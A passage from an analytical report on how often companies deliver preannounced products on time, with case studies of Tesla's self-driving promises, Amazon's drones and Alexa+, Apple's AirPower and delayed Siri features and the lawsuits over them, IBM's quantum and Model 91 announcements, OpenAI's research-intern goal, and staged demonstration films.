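These studies measure how late products arrived, but none records when a product first worked inside the company, so they reveal little about how far private work was ahead of what the public had seen. A product that arrives six months late may have worked on the day of the announcement and then needed more testing, cheaper parts or a manager's approval, while one that arrives on time may have been only an idea when the company announced it. The 47 per cent therefore does not measure the share of software companies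 that announced products they did not have.

Companies also sometimes choose to be late. Petrich and Wies (2023), in *Investor Intelligence and Firm Innovation Behavior*, studied 1,302 preannouncements by 289 software and technology companies and found that a product was more likely to be late if the share price had reacted badly to its announcement. The link was less pronounced where managers had difficulty interpreting the market's reaction. This suggests that some managers delayed to rework the product or its launch in response to the criticism, and that the link doesn't exist only because investors spotted the weaker projects.

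Cancelled products are another gap in the data, because they have no release date to compare with the promised one. Berchicci and colleagues removed eight of their 117 cases, leaving 109, because the companies had announced a drive and never shipped it. Counting those eight as broken promises would raise the share of failures from about 35 to 39 per cent. They report that including such companies did not change their conclusions about which companies were late.

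The correction could be larger for software. If 7 per cent of announced products were cancelled, as with disk drives, and the sample of 123 products left them out, 51 per cent of announcements would have ended in a long delay or no product. In the Standish survey, more than 30 per cent of software projects were cancelled, and a rate of 30 per cent would raise the share to 63 per cent. Companies probably cancel announced products less readily than unannounced ones, so 63 per cent is better treated as a high estimate.

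The share-price studies miss delays that companies never announced. *Unfortunately The Introduction Of Our New Product Will Be Delayed* (Schatzel, Calantone and Droge, 2008) surveyed US manufacturers that preannounce products and asked how willing they would be to announce a delay or cancellation. Companies were more willing if they cared about building a reputation, worked in an innovative industry, or had customers who needed to spend money preparing for the product. Samples of announced delays probably contain too many such companies, and investors might react differently to the delays that other companies don't announce.

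These counts exclude the many products that companies announce only at release. In Schatzel and colleagues' survey, just under a third of manufacturers generally announced products in advance. Even in the computer and telecommunications industries, 82 of the 201 managers who answered Wu and colleagues had made no preannouncement in two years. The studies therefore estimate only how often companies that preannounce products fail to deliver as promised. A company that finishes its products in secret could have a long private lead every time without affecting these figures.

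A product can also arrive on time but fall short of what was announced, because a company running late can drop features or accept more faults to meet the date. Wu and colleagues recognise this trade-off between punctuality and quality, but their survey measured only delay.

### Online services and AI models

No comparable count seems to have appeared since 2015. Petrich and Wies have the most similar large sample, but they study what makes a delay more likely rather than how common delays are. Mitchell's data run to 2018 but cover products already known to be late, so they can't give a rate either. Researchers have paid far more attention to share prices. *Product introduction events and stock returns* (Grube, Maier and Bijmolt, 2025) combines 1,024 estimates from 58 studies of how markets respond to new products.

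A new count would be harder. Software in the 1980s and 1990s usually came in a box and was either on sale or not. An online service may reach a few users in a trial, then paying customers in one country, and everyone else months later. Microsoft's public roadmap for its Copilot AI products lists an estimated date for when each feature will *begin* to appear, and a company can meet such a date while most of its customers are still waiting.

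Microsoft removes an entry from its public roadmap once it has released, cancelled or postponed the feature, so a researcher who looks only at today's page will miss many of the delays and cancellations. Outside trackers preserve some of them. CloudScout's *2025 cw 43 microsoft 365 roadmap changes* (2025) shows that a feature for editing Copilot documents in Outlook's mobile app moved from August 2025 to March 2026, and that another Copilot feature moved by one month. But a list of changed dates leaves out the features that stayed on schedule, so it cannot be used to calculate how often features are late. For that, researchers would have to save the whole roadmap regularly and follow every entry until the feature is released or cancelled.

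Many AI products would not count as preannounced, because they are available the day they are announced. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025), a list from the company's annual developers' conference, tells readers they can try many of the items the same day. Microsoft announced on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, was "available today" in Copilot.

The old percentages would therefore be a poor guide to AI models even if software companies had not changed their habits since 1995. The findings about which products run late are more likely to carry over. An AI feature promised for a particular date still needs several departments to finish their parts and may depend on a technique that nobody has yet made reliable. Apple's delayed Siri features had much in common with the late software of the 1990s. They were innovative, Apple announced them while competitors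 were releasing AI products, and it had told customers roughly when to expect them.

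## Which well-known promises were kept, and which slipped?

The studies of late products give averages, which don't show what happened to any single promise. The six promises in this table each came with a date that has now passed. They are here because they are famous, and some are famous mainly because they went wrong, so they can illustrate why promises succeed or fail but not how often they do.

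| Promise | Due | Shown in public before then | Result by December 2026 | Slip in months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: owners can summon a driverless car from across the country | January 2018 | Cars parking themselves over short distances; a film of a Tesla driving itself | Not available | 106 so far |
| Amazon: drone delivery | December 2018 | A film in 2013; a small British trial from 2016 | Regular US deliveries began in December 2022 | 48 |
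| Apple: AirPower charging mat | End of 2018 | A preview at a launch event | Cancelled in March 2019 | Never delivered |
| Amazon: free preview of a rebuilt Alexa | End of 2023 | A recorded video and a live demonstration | First US customers in March 2025, all US customers in February 2026 | 15 or 25 |
| IBM: a quantum chip with more than 1,000 qubits | End of 2023 | Chips with 127 and 433 qubits | A 1,121-qubit chip in December 2023 | 0 |
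| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Coding agents already on sale | Met, by OpenAI's own definition | 0 |

### Tesla's driverless cars

In January 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that in about two years owners would be able to summon their cars from anywhere connected by land. His example, which Gizmodo quotes, was an owner in Los Angeles whose car was in New York. Nearly nine years after that deadline, Tesla's customers still can't buy a car that can cross a continent with nobody inside.

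Musk also promised a demonstration. In October 2016 Tesla said all its new cars had the hardware for "level 5" autonomy, which means driving anywhere without a human. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported that Musk expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, though he also said that validating the software and winning regulators' approval would take time. The following spring Musk narrowed the date to November or December, according to BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself From New York* (2017), but Tesla did not make the drive.

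Tesla could perhaps have staged the trip with software written specially for it, but HotHardware's *Elon Musk Wildly Claims Tesla EVs Will Be Able Drive Autonomously Coast-to-Coast* reports that the company dropped that plan because Musk thought it would be cheating. In April 2019 Musk again promised the drive within the year, this time with the software that customers had, and again it did not happen. At the end of 2025, eight years after the original date, a Tesla owner named David Moss reported crossing the country without once taking over from the software, though he sat in the driver's seat throughout.

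In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In January 2025 he promised paid rides in Austin, Texas, that June, in cars that needed no supervision. The service opened on time, but with a Tesla employee in the front seat of each car. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) dates the first rides without an employee in the car to 22 January 2026, seven months later, and in only a few cars.

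Musk also said that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. By July 2026 it covered only a handful of cities, often just their outlying areas, and The Standard describes executives speaking more cautiously about its growth. In September Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin. Tesla had more than 200 vehicles carrying passengers without a safety driver, compared with more than 4,000 vehicles at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*).

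In October 2026 Tesla said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that owners would add their cars to a fleet managed by Tesla, and that the cars would drive themselves only where the taxis already operate. This is much less than the cross-country journey described in the 2016 tweet.

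On 3 December Musk went further, telling shareholders he was 99 per cent confident that Tesla's unsupervised systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that this is Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance. The forecast also doesn't define "work". The software could be capable of driving in every country at the end of 2027 while most countries still forbid its use without a driver.

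### Amazon's delivery drones

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed a television interviewer a film of an eight-rotor drone carrying a package to a customer. According to the transcript of 60 Minutes' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he said the drones flew themselves to a set of coordinates and could deliver packages of up to five pounds within half an hour. He called it a research project that was "years away". When pressed for a date, he said that it couldn't be before 2015, because the aviation rules would not be ready, but that four or five years seemed possible.

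The forecast became bolder as others repeated it. The next day The Washington Times (2013) reported Bezos as saying that drones would be doing much of Amazon's delivering within five years. He had said only that the drones would work and that five years might be enough, not how much of the delivering they would do.

How far Amazon's forecast slipped depends on which version is used. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in December 2016, in a small private trial near Cambridge, England. If that counts, the forecast came true two years early. Regular deliveries to ordinary US customers began in December 2022, about four years late, in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas. The newspaper's version has not come true. Amazon closed the Lockeford site in 2024 and opened others, but in 2025 its drones still served only parts of a few metropolitan areas.

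The table uses the second reading, which is the fairest because Bezos was describing a service that customers could order from. But he was making a hedged guess about an early project, and treating it as a promised release date makes Amazon look less reliable than it was.

### AirPower and the rebuilt Alexa

Apple announced AirPower on 12 September 2017 in its iPhone 8 press release, *iPhone 8 and iPhone 8 Plus* (2017). It gave a "sneak peek" of the mat, which was to charge an iPhone, an Apple Watch and a pair of AirPods at once and was "coming in 2018". AirPower was harder to make than the ordinary Belkin and mophie charging mats mentioned in the same release, because Apple wanted customers to be able to put their devices anywhere on it.

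Apple's AirPower mat needed many overlapping coils to charge several devices placed anywhere on it. In 2018, people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that Apple was struggling with this, as well as with software and overheating, according to Bloomberg's *Apple scraps plan for AirPower charger in rare product retreat*. The mat had not been released by the end of that year, and Apple cancelled it on 29 March 2019, saying that it would not meet the company's "high standards". The boxes for new AirPods that went on sale that month still referred to the mat.

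MacRumors' *Early Prototype Shows Why Apple Abandoned AirPower* (2023) describes an early prototype that worked but could burn or melt the devices on it. It was far from safe to sell, and even an outsider who knew it existed would have had little idea how long the remaining work would take. In 2020 Apple released the MagSafe Duo, which avoided the hardest part of AirPower's design by charging only two devices, each in a fixed place.

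Amazon showed more of its product. In September 2023 it presented a version of Alexa, its voice assistant, that ran on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Press Herald (2023) reported that the company used a recorded video and a live demonstration, in which David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, had to repeat some requests. In an interview transcribed in Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023), Limp said that anyone with an Alexa device would be able to try a free preview by the end of the year. In its own announcement, Amazon said only that US customers would get a preview "soon".

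The new Alexa already worked inside the company when Amazon announced it, at least by a weak standard. In Amazon's post, an executive mentions having used the new capabilities for the past few months. Amazon therefore had a private lead of some months, but still released the product more than a year late.

Former employees explained why to Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*. One said that the new model had failed Amazon's "go/no-go" criteria, its tests for whether a product may launch. Another said that the demonstration had shown conversation, while customers mostly relied on Alexa to carry out commands, and Amazon had to add conversation without breaking the commands. A language model that sometimes makes things up is tolerable in a chat window but less so when it controls lights and locks. Amazon replied that the former employees' information was "dated",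 although many of them had left within the previous six months.

Amazon began releasing the assistant, renamed Alexa+, on 31 March 2025. Some features from a second demonstration that February, including ordering takeaway food, did not yet meet the company's standards, according to internal documents described in The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon's AI assistant Alexa+ launches with some missing features*. Amazon did not open Alexa+ to everyone in the United States until 4 February 2026. Limp had promised the preview to anyone with a device, so the delay is better measured to that date (25 months) than to the first release (15 months).

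The product Amazon released also differed from the one it had shown. Amazon (2026) says that Alexa+ has an "entirely new architecture" and uses models from Anthropic as well as its own. By the end of October 2026, Alexa+ had reached 13 countries, most of them still in early access, and Amazon planned to add more than ten others in 2027.

### IBM's qubits and OpenAI's intern

IBM and OpenAI both met their dates. In September 2020 IBM published a roadmap for its quantum computers, which store information in units called qubits. The company promised a chip with 127 qubits in 2021, one with 433 in 2022 and one with 1,121 by the end of 2023. It announced the three chips in November 2021, November 2022 and December 2023, each with the promised number of qubits.

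The intermediate targets made this promise unusually easy to follow. By the end of 2022, outsiders knew that IBM had met two yearly targets in a row and could reasonably expect it to meet the next. The public had no comparable targets for judging AirPower.

But the qubit count is a poor measure of a quantum computer, because qubits make errors, and a larger chip with the same error rate may solve no more problems. IBM said that the 1,121-qubit chip, Condor, performed about as well as the 433-qubit one. On the same day it introduced Heron, a 133-qubit chip with far fewer errors, and made that the basis of its next machines. IBM had kept its promise, but the number of qubits was no longer the most important measure. In June 2025 it set a different kind of goal, a machine that can correct its own errors, due in 2029.

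Announcing OpenAI's target in a livestream on 28 October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

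On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026).

This ratio is good evidence of internal deployment because it shows that the staff rely heavily on the agents, but it doesn't measure how much of the agents' work is useful. An organisation could reach 3.1 with agents that succeed nearly every time, or with agents that fail often but cost so little that people run several at once. The definition gives no success rate either, so a system that "can" carry out three-day tasks might complete one in five or nine in ten.

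### Who decides whether a target has been met

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the assessment. The same is largely true of IBM, which chose qubit count as its measure and announced the count itself. These cases might suggest that companies keep the promises they judge for themselves.

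The other cases don't fit that conclusion so well. Apple cancelled AirPower because it didn't meet the company's own standards. Amazon held back the new Alexa because it didn't meet Amazon's own criteria, even though releasing it would have spared the company a lot of embarrassment. Both companies were strict because millions of customers would soon have tested the products themselves, for example by trying to charge their phones on AirPower.

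IBM and OpenAI faced much less of that pressure. A customer who rents time on a quantum computer does not need the largest chip IBM has made, and OpenAI's intern only had to be useful to OpenAI's own researchers. Whether outsiders will later use the result and find out if it works therefore matters more than who judges the target. A company can count a research target as met without that test. Such a target is also easier to meet, because the company needn't make the result cheap, simple or safe enough for strangers.

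IBM's target was still much more specific than OpenAI's. "More than 1,000 qubits" meant the same thing in 2020 and in 2023, and other physicists could have objected if IBM had counted oddly. "Intern" can mean anything from a student who needs constant help to one who produces publishable work. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement therefore ruled out few outcomes, so meeting it on time is weaker evidence of how well the company can forecast its own progress.

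The goal for March 2028 is more demanding. Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions, and deciding whether a question was worth asking is harder than checking whether it completed an assigned task. OpenAI could make the goal much easier to judge by saying in advance what kinds of project the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much human help it may have.

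### Parts and whole services

IBM had promised a component. It had to make one chip work near absolute zero in its own laboratory, with its own engineers looking after it, and the chip didn't have to be useful to a customer. The companies that slipped had promised whole products or services, which depend on many things working at once in places the company doesn't control.

For Alexa this meant connecting a language model to hundreds of thousands of devices and services, many of them made by other companies. Goldman's sources also describe separate teams for music, home controls and shopping that each wanted to adjust the same model for their own purposes. An improvement for one team could make the model worse for another. Wu and colleagues' survey found shorter delays where departments coordinated well, and Alexa is an example of poor coordination and a longer delay.

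Tesla claimed early on that every car built since October 2016 had the hardware for full autonomy, which made it seem that only software and approval were missing. But nobody could know what hardware would be enough until the software worked. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many cars whose owners had bought the self-driving package, including cars built years after the original claim.

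This distinction is useful for reading a company's announcements, but it has exceptions. Many components arrive late, as they did for the disk-drive makers in Berchicci and colleagues' study. AirPower was fairly simple compared with a taxi service, yet it was the only one of the six that its company abandoned.

### How much regulators explain

Amazon's drones and Tesla's cars both need government permission, and both have slipped by years. Amazon said in 2013 that the main obstacle was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Fortune (2013) noted that FAA rules then required an operator to keep even a small drone in sight. That rule made a service with a ten-mile range impossible.

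The dates suggest that regulation was only part of the problem. The FAA certified Amazon as a drone airline in August 2020, about 20 months after the end of Bezos's forecast. Regular deliveries began 28 months later, partly because Amazon needed further approvals. But Bezos had told 60 Minutes that the hard part was making drones reliable enough that they could not land on somebody's head. If the FAA was waiting for proof of that, the regulatory delay was also an engineering delay.

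Tesla provides a better test because it operates under different rules in different states. Texas had few restrictions on driverless cars in June 2025, and the law didn't require anyone in the front seats. Tesla still put employees there in Austin for seven months, presumably because it thought its cars needed them. In California, where the rules are stricter, Lambert reports that Tesla still uses safety drivers because it doesn't want to give the state the data that a driverless permit requires. Waymo has obtained such permits there, so the rules cannot explain why Waymo has thousands of driverless cars and Tesla has hundreds.

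Regulation probably matters more for the forecast that Tesla's cars will work everywhere on Earth in 2027. According to Ehsan, nine EU countries had approved Tesla's driving software by the autumn of 2026, and only with a driver supervising it. Even if the software were perfect, many more governments would have to approve it within a year.

### From one success to reliability

Musk's cross-country drive would have been an impressive demonstration, but it would have said surprisingly little about whether a Tesla could do without a driver. Suppose that a car makes a serious mistake at random, on average once every *m* miles. The chance of it driving *n* miles without one is:

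chance of a clean drive = e^(−n/m)

A car that makes a serious mistake every 930 miles on average has a 5 per cent chance of driving the roughly 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without one. A single clean trip therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the car makes serious mistakes no more often than that. At that rate, an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to take over about 14 times a year. A clean trip is even weaker evidence if the company can make repeated attempts and publish the best one.

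Estimating the rate of rare accidents takes far more evidence. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the same formula, a company's cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard. Lambert puts Tesla's unsupervised total at nearly 2 million miles by October.

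This is why a company can be sincere, have a working prototype and still miss its date by years. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten may take a few months and look like rapid progress. To go from a mistake every thousand miles to one every million, engineers must find the unusual situations that occur across a thousand times as many miles, and they have never seen most of them. Amazon's staff had the same trouble with the many ways people phrase a request, and Apple's Siri features later failed for a similar reason.

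OpenAI's intern didn't have to complete this last step. An agent that fails fairly often is still useful to a researcher, who can check its work and discard what is wrong, but a passenger asleep in a Cybercab can't catch the car's mistakes.

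## Have large companies announced products that did not yet work internally?

Amazon's staff had been using the new Alexa for months when the company announced it, but other large companies have announced products at a much earlier stage. In 1964 IBM announced a computer it had not built. Tesla and Google published videos that made their software look more capable than it was. Apple introduced the iPhone with a prototype that tended to crash unless the presenter followed a rehearsed routine.

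The new Siri is the hardest case to judge. Apple advertised it for about six months before postponing it, and an Apple executive and a former Apple engineer disagree about whether it worked at all when the company first showed it. Google explained how it made its film, but most of what outsiders know about the other four cases comes from lawsuits, leaks and an engineer's memories. Similar cases may never have become public, so these five can't show how common the practice is.

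### What Apple announced and advertised

At its developers' conference on 10 June 2024, Apple said that over the following year Siri would gain the ability to use personal information from the user's messages, email and other apps, understand what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps. *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2025), which the law firm Bernstein Litowitz filed for a police pension fund that owned Apple shares, describes the demonstrations, in which Siri appeared to find the number on the user's driving licence and to gather flight details and lunch plans from several apps.

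Such requests are hard to handle reliably because several steps must all work. To answer "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri has to find the right message, pick out the flight and check it against live tracking. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the request succeeds only 73 per cent of the time. For the request to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

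Apple used the features to sell the iPhone 16, released that September. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey sees a familiar person, asks Siri for the name of someone from a meeting at a café the month before, and gets it immediately. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), written on behalf of iPhone buyers, Apple ran its advertisements during baseball playoffs and American football games, on YouTube and in cinemas.

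In October Apple released some of its other AI features and put the words "Available now" on a web page that also described the new Siri. In January 2025 Tim Cook, then chief executive, told investors that the more capable Siri would arrive "over the next several months". On 7 March Apple said the work was taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year". It withdrew the Ramsey advertisement the same day. Gruber pointed out that month that nobody outside Apple had yet seen the features work, even under supervision.

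In most economic models of early announcement, customers wait for the new product and can see how good it is before they pay. But Apple's customers bought phones in September for software that would come later, so the delay made some of them lose money as well as time. Apple also had good reason to promote this feature. In a Morgan Stanley survey that both sets of plaintiffs cite, prospective iPhone buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any of Apple's other AI features.

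### Was there a working version in June 2024?

In June 2025 Federighi told The Wall Street Journal that Apple had filmed "real working software, with a real large language model". According to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Personalized Siri Features Have Still Yet to Launch*, he told two other journalists that the new Siri was delayed because Apple's first design was too limited to become reliable enough. By the spring of 2025, he said, the company had decided to move to a second design.

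An anonymous former senior engineer gives a very different account in Kessler Topaz's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which the law firm filed for shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service. The engineer helped train and test the language model from about September 2024 to February 2025. According to the engineer, there was no actual product in June 2024, and Apple had shown only what the software might look like if the model existed.

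The engineer's team first ran the software on iPhones around December 2024 or January 2025, after months of working late and on weekends. It still had only an even chance of working, and some features worked one day but not the next. The team narrowed its efforts to the requests Apple had promoted in public. After Federighi, and probably Cook, tried the software on their own phones, Apple's leaders decided they could not release it.

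The engineer saw the winter tests but joined the team three months after the conference, so the claim about June is second-hand. No one has cross-examined the engineer. The complaint also cites a report in The Information, in which another former employee said the June demonstrations surprised members of the Siri team because they had never seen working versions. The only new element they had tested was a coloured ribbon of light around the edge of the screen. But one team at a large, secretive company could easily have been unaware of a version that another group had built.

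Bloomberg's report of a "barely working prototype" implies that Apple had something that ran. The shareholders' lawyers take the phrase to describe June 2024, but Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* applies it to the autumn. June is more likely, because Bloomberg's story, as carried by The Edge Malaysia, connects the prototype with the announcement. The shareholders' complaint is inconsistent about whether the prototype worked. In the introduction they accept that Apple "barely had a functional prototype", but they later claim that no functional model existed.

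These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A small group could have connected a language model to a few prepared messages and calendar entries, perhaps on a server, and filmed it handling the scripted requests. Both Federighi, who called it real working software, and an engineer who later had to make it run on customers' phones and said there had been no product, could then have been honest. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit the engineer's suggestion that the model itself did not exist. Apple could settle the matter by publishing dated test records or unedited footage from the spring of 2024.

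In March 2025, nine months after the announcement, the features worked unreliably. Walker showed the Siri staff working examples that month and put the success rate at two-thirds to 80 per cent. The New York Times reported a month later that Siri had been wrong on almost a third of requests in internal tests. The two reports agree, although they may have shared sources. The state of the features in June 2024 is much less certain, and it is disputed whether they worked on prepared examples or not at all.

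The National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up to police itself, asked Apple to support the claims on its "Available now" page. Apple supplied demonstrations and other evidence for several features but none for the new Siri. The shareholders' lawyers call this a "tacit admission" that Apple could not provide any.

That is weak evidence, because Apple had little to gain from proving that a prototype existed once it had told the Division that the features were late and that it was correcting its advertising. The Division concluded that the page wrongly suggested that customers could already use the new Siri. It made no finding about the Ramsey advertisement, because Apple had agreed to drop it.

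The iPhone buyers' lawyers go further, claiming that Apple admitted in March 2025 that the new Siri did not exist when the advertising began. In its statement that month, Apple made no such admission. It said it had been working on the features and needed more time.

### A $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple in March 2025, and the court combined similar suits with his. The buyers' lawyers filed their last complaint on 1 May 2026. News of a $250 million settlement appeared four days later, and the judge gave it preliminary approval in July, according to reports collected in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). No court therefore decided whether the complaint's claims were true.

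The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or either iPhone 15 Pro model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. They have until 21 December 2026 to claim and will receive up to $95 per phone, depending on how many apply (Lake, 2026, *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*). The judge will consider final approval on 24 February 2027. Apple admits no wrongdoing and told Reuters it had settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features".

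Apple could have expected to win and still preferred to settle. The buyers' experts estimated that customers had overpaid by $61.06 per phone, or roughly $2.3 billion across about 37 million eligible phones. The settlement is about 11 per cent of that. If losing would have cost Apple the full amount and winning nothing, settling was cheaper as long as its chance of losing was above 11 per cent. Legal fees and bad publicity would make settling worthwhile at an even lower chance of losing.

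The small percentage does not show that the buyers had a weak case either. They might have lost at trial, and even if they had won, appeals could have delayed payment for years.

Even a judgment against Apple might not have established whether the company had a working prototype in June 2024. The buyers complained that they had paid for features they did not get. Their loss was the same with or without a prototype, so they did not need to prove what Apple's engineers had running to win.

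### The shareholders' case

Shareholders have to show what Apple knew because they accuse it of fraud, partly over Siri. They allege that executives told investors the Siri features were on their way while knowing that Apple had no working model and was far from releasing one.

Apple argues that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two features would take longer than expected, according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026). That defence could succeed even if the software barely ran, since executives may sincerely have believed that their engineers would finish it in time. Apple also calls it a "massive and unsupported leap" to blame fraud for the fall in its share price, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance*.

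Apple has a point about some of those falls. The shareholders' lawyers cite a 4.8 per cent drop on the first trading day after Apple announced the delay, but the S&P 500 fell 2.7 per cent that day. They also link a 9.2 per cent drop on 3 April 2025 to a critical column in The Wall Street Journal. But President Trump had announced large tariffs the evening before on the Asian countries where Apple makes most of its products, and the market fell nearly 5 per cent on 3 April. The column probably explains little of the rest of Apple's drop.

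On 25 February 2026 Apple asked Judge Noël Wise to dismiss the suit. The lawyers' case page, Kessler Topaz's *Apple, Inc*, reports that both sides have finished their written arguments, and lists no decision. At this stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. A ruling for the shareholders would therefore not establish that Apple had no prototype, but it would let their lawyers demand Apple's emails and test results, which could show what the software did in June 2024.

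### Siri in late 2026

Apple released the new Siri on 14 September 2026 as part of iOS 27, its latest iPhone software, but still calls it a beta. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) lists the same three abilities that Apple announced in 2024. Outsiders had been trying them since early summer. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was enthusiastic after a month's use, while Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found the new Siri practical but plain.

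Apple had promised the features within a year of June 2024, so they were about 15 months late. If Federighi is right that the software worked when Apple filmed it, the private lead was zero or slightly positive. If it first worked in the tests that the engineer describes, the lead was about minus six months. The lead was minus 27 months if measured to the day when Apple was willing to release the software to all its customers.

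The release doesn't show that the 2024 version was nearly ready. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the models behind the new Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple delivered what it had described, but with another company's technology and after abandoning its original design.

### IBM's Model 91

Sixty years earlier, IBM announced a product when it clearly had no working version. In August 1963 Control Data, a much smaller company, unveiled the 6600, a computer about three times as fast as IBM's best. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr, sent his executives an angry memo asking how they had lost the lead to a laboratory of 34 people. In 1964 IBM told customers that its new System/360 range would include a machine to compete with the 6600. After changes of plan and name, that machine became the Model 91.

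IBM had engineers designing such a machine but had not built one. It delivered the first Model 91, to NASA, in late 1967, and made fewer than twenty. Control Data complained that customers had held off buying the 6600 in the meantime, and in December 1968 it sued IBM, accusing it of selling "paper machines and phantom computers".

The US government brought its own antitrust suit a month later. Its complaint alleged that IBM had announced new models when it knew it probably could not finish them on time. The government did not object to IBM announcing a computer before building it, which was normal for such large machines. The case therefore depended on what IBM's managers had believed about the schedule, as the shareholders' case against Apple does now.

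Neither suit resolved the question. IBM settled with Control Data in 1973, selling it a valuable computer-services business on generous terms. As part of the deal, Control Data destroyed its computerised index of IBM's internal documents, which the government's lawyers had hoped to use. The government dropped its case in 1982, after a trial of more than six years. Fisher and his co-authors argue that reputation would have deterred IBM from bluffing, but their argument calls for some caution because Fisher had been IBM's chief economic witness.

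IBM did build the Model 91, but the date it announced may have been a bluff or merely optimistic. A bluff about the date could have worked even on customers who knew IBM had not built the machine yet, because they were relying on the company's promise about when it would.

### Tesla's film of a car driving itself

In October 2016, Tesla announced that its new cars had the hardware for full autonomy and released a film. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. The car travelled from a house to Tesla's offices in Palo Alto, let its driver out and parked. Musk tweeted that it had done so with "no human input at all".

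In 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company had made the film. The lawsuit concerned the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a motorway barrier in 2018 while Autopilot was on. Elluswamy said that the car in the film followed a route Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand. Drivers had taken control during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said that the film showed what Tesla could build into the system and was not meant to show what customers could use in 2016.

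Emails that Bloomberg obtained in 2023 support this. Before the filming, Musk told staff they could write some of the car's behaviour specially for the demonstration and replace it with ordinary software later. He also wrote that he would tell the public what the car *would* be able to do, not what it could do on delivery, but the caption and his tweet both described these abilities in the present tense.

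A report Tesla filed with California also gives some idea of how well its software worked. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the system gives up control or the driver takes it back. For October and November 2016, Tesla reported 182 such events in 550 miles, or about one every three miles. At that rate, a car would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of completing a ten-mile trip without one. A car on a mapped and rehearsed route would probably do better, and Tesla could keep filming until it had a good run.

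Tesla settled with Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial. Elluswamy's testimony is still useful evidence because he gave it under oath and it embarrassed his employer.

### Google's film of Gemini

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, its new family of AI models, with a six-minute film in which Gemini appears to chat with a person about what they are doing with their hands. When the person makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, Gemini soon appears to recognise the game. Viewers could reasonably think that Gemini was watching a video and listening to someone speak. Google wrote in a note under the film that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

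Google confirmed to Bloomberg the next day that it had in fact given the model still images from the footage and typed instructions. It had already explained the method in a blog post at the launch. To get the answer about the game, Google showed Gemini pictures of all three gestures together and asked what the person was doing, adding "Hint: it's a game."

Gemini therefore produced real answers, and it could recognise the game from photographs. To hold a live conversation about a video, a system must also work out which moments matter, decide when to speak, and reply within a second or so. The film provided no evidence that Gemini could do any of these things.

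In May 2024 Google demonstrated a prototype called Project Astra, which did talk about what a phone's camera showed, and in the spring of 2025 it began giving customers a similar feature. Google had not promised a date, so it missed no deadline. But someone who took the film literally would have thought Google already had a capability that it could not sell until well over a year later.

### The iPhone prototype of January 2007

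Steve Jobs demonstrated the first iPhone to a live audience on 9 January 2007, using real devices. Fred Vogelstein described their condition in The New York Times Magazine in 2013, relying largely on Andy Grignon, a senior engineer on the project. The prototypes could play part of a song or video but often crashed before the end. They usually worked if the user sent an email and then browsed the web, but not in the opposite order.

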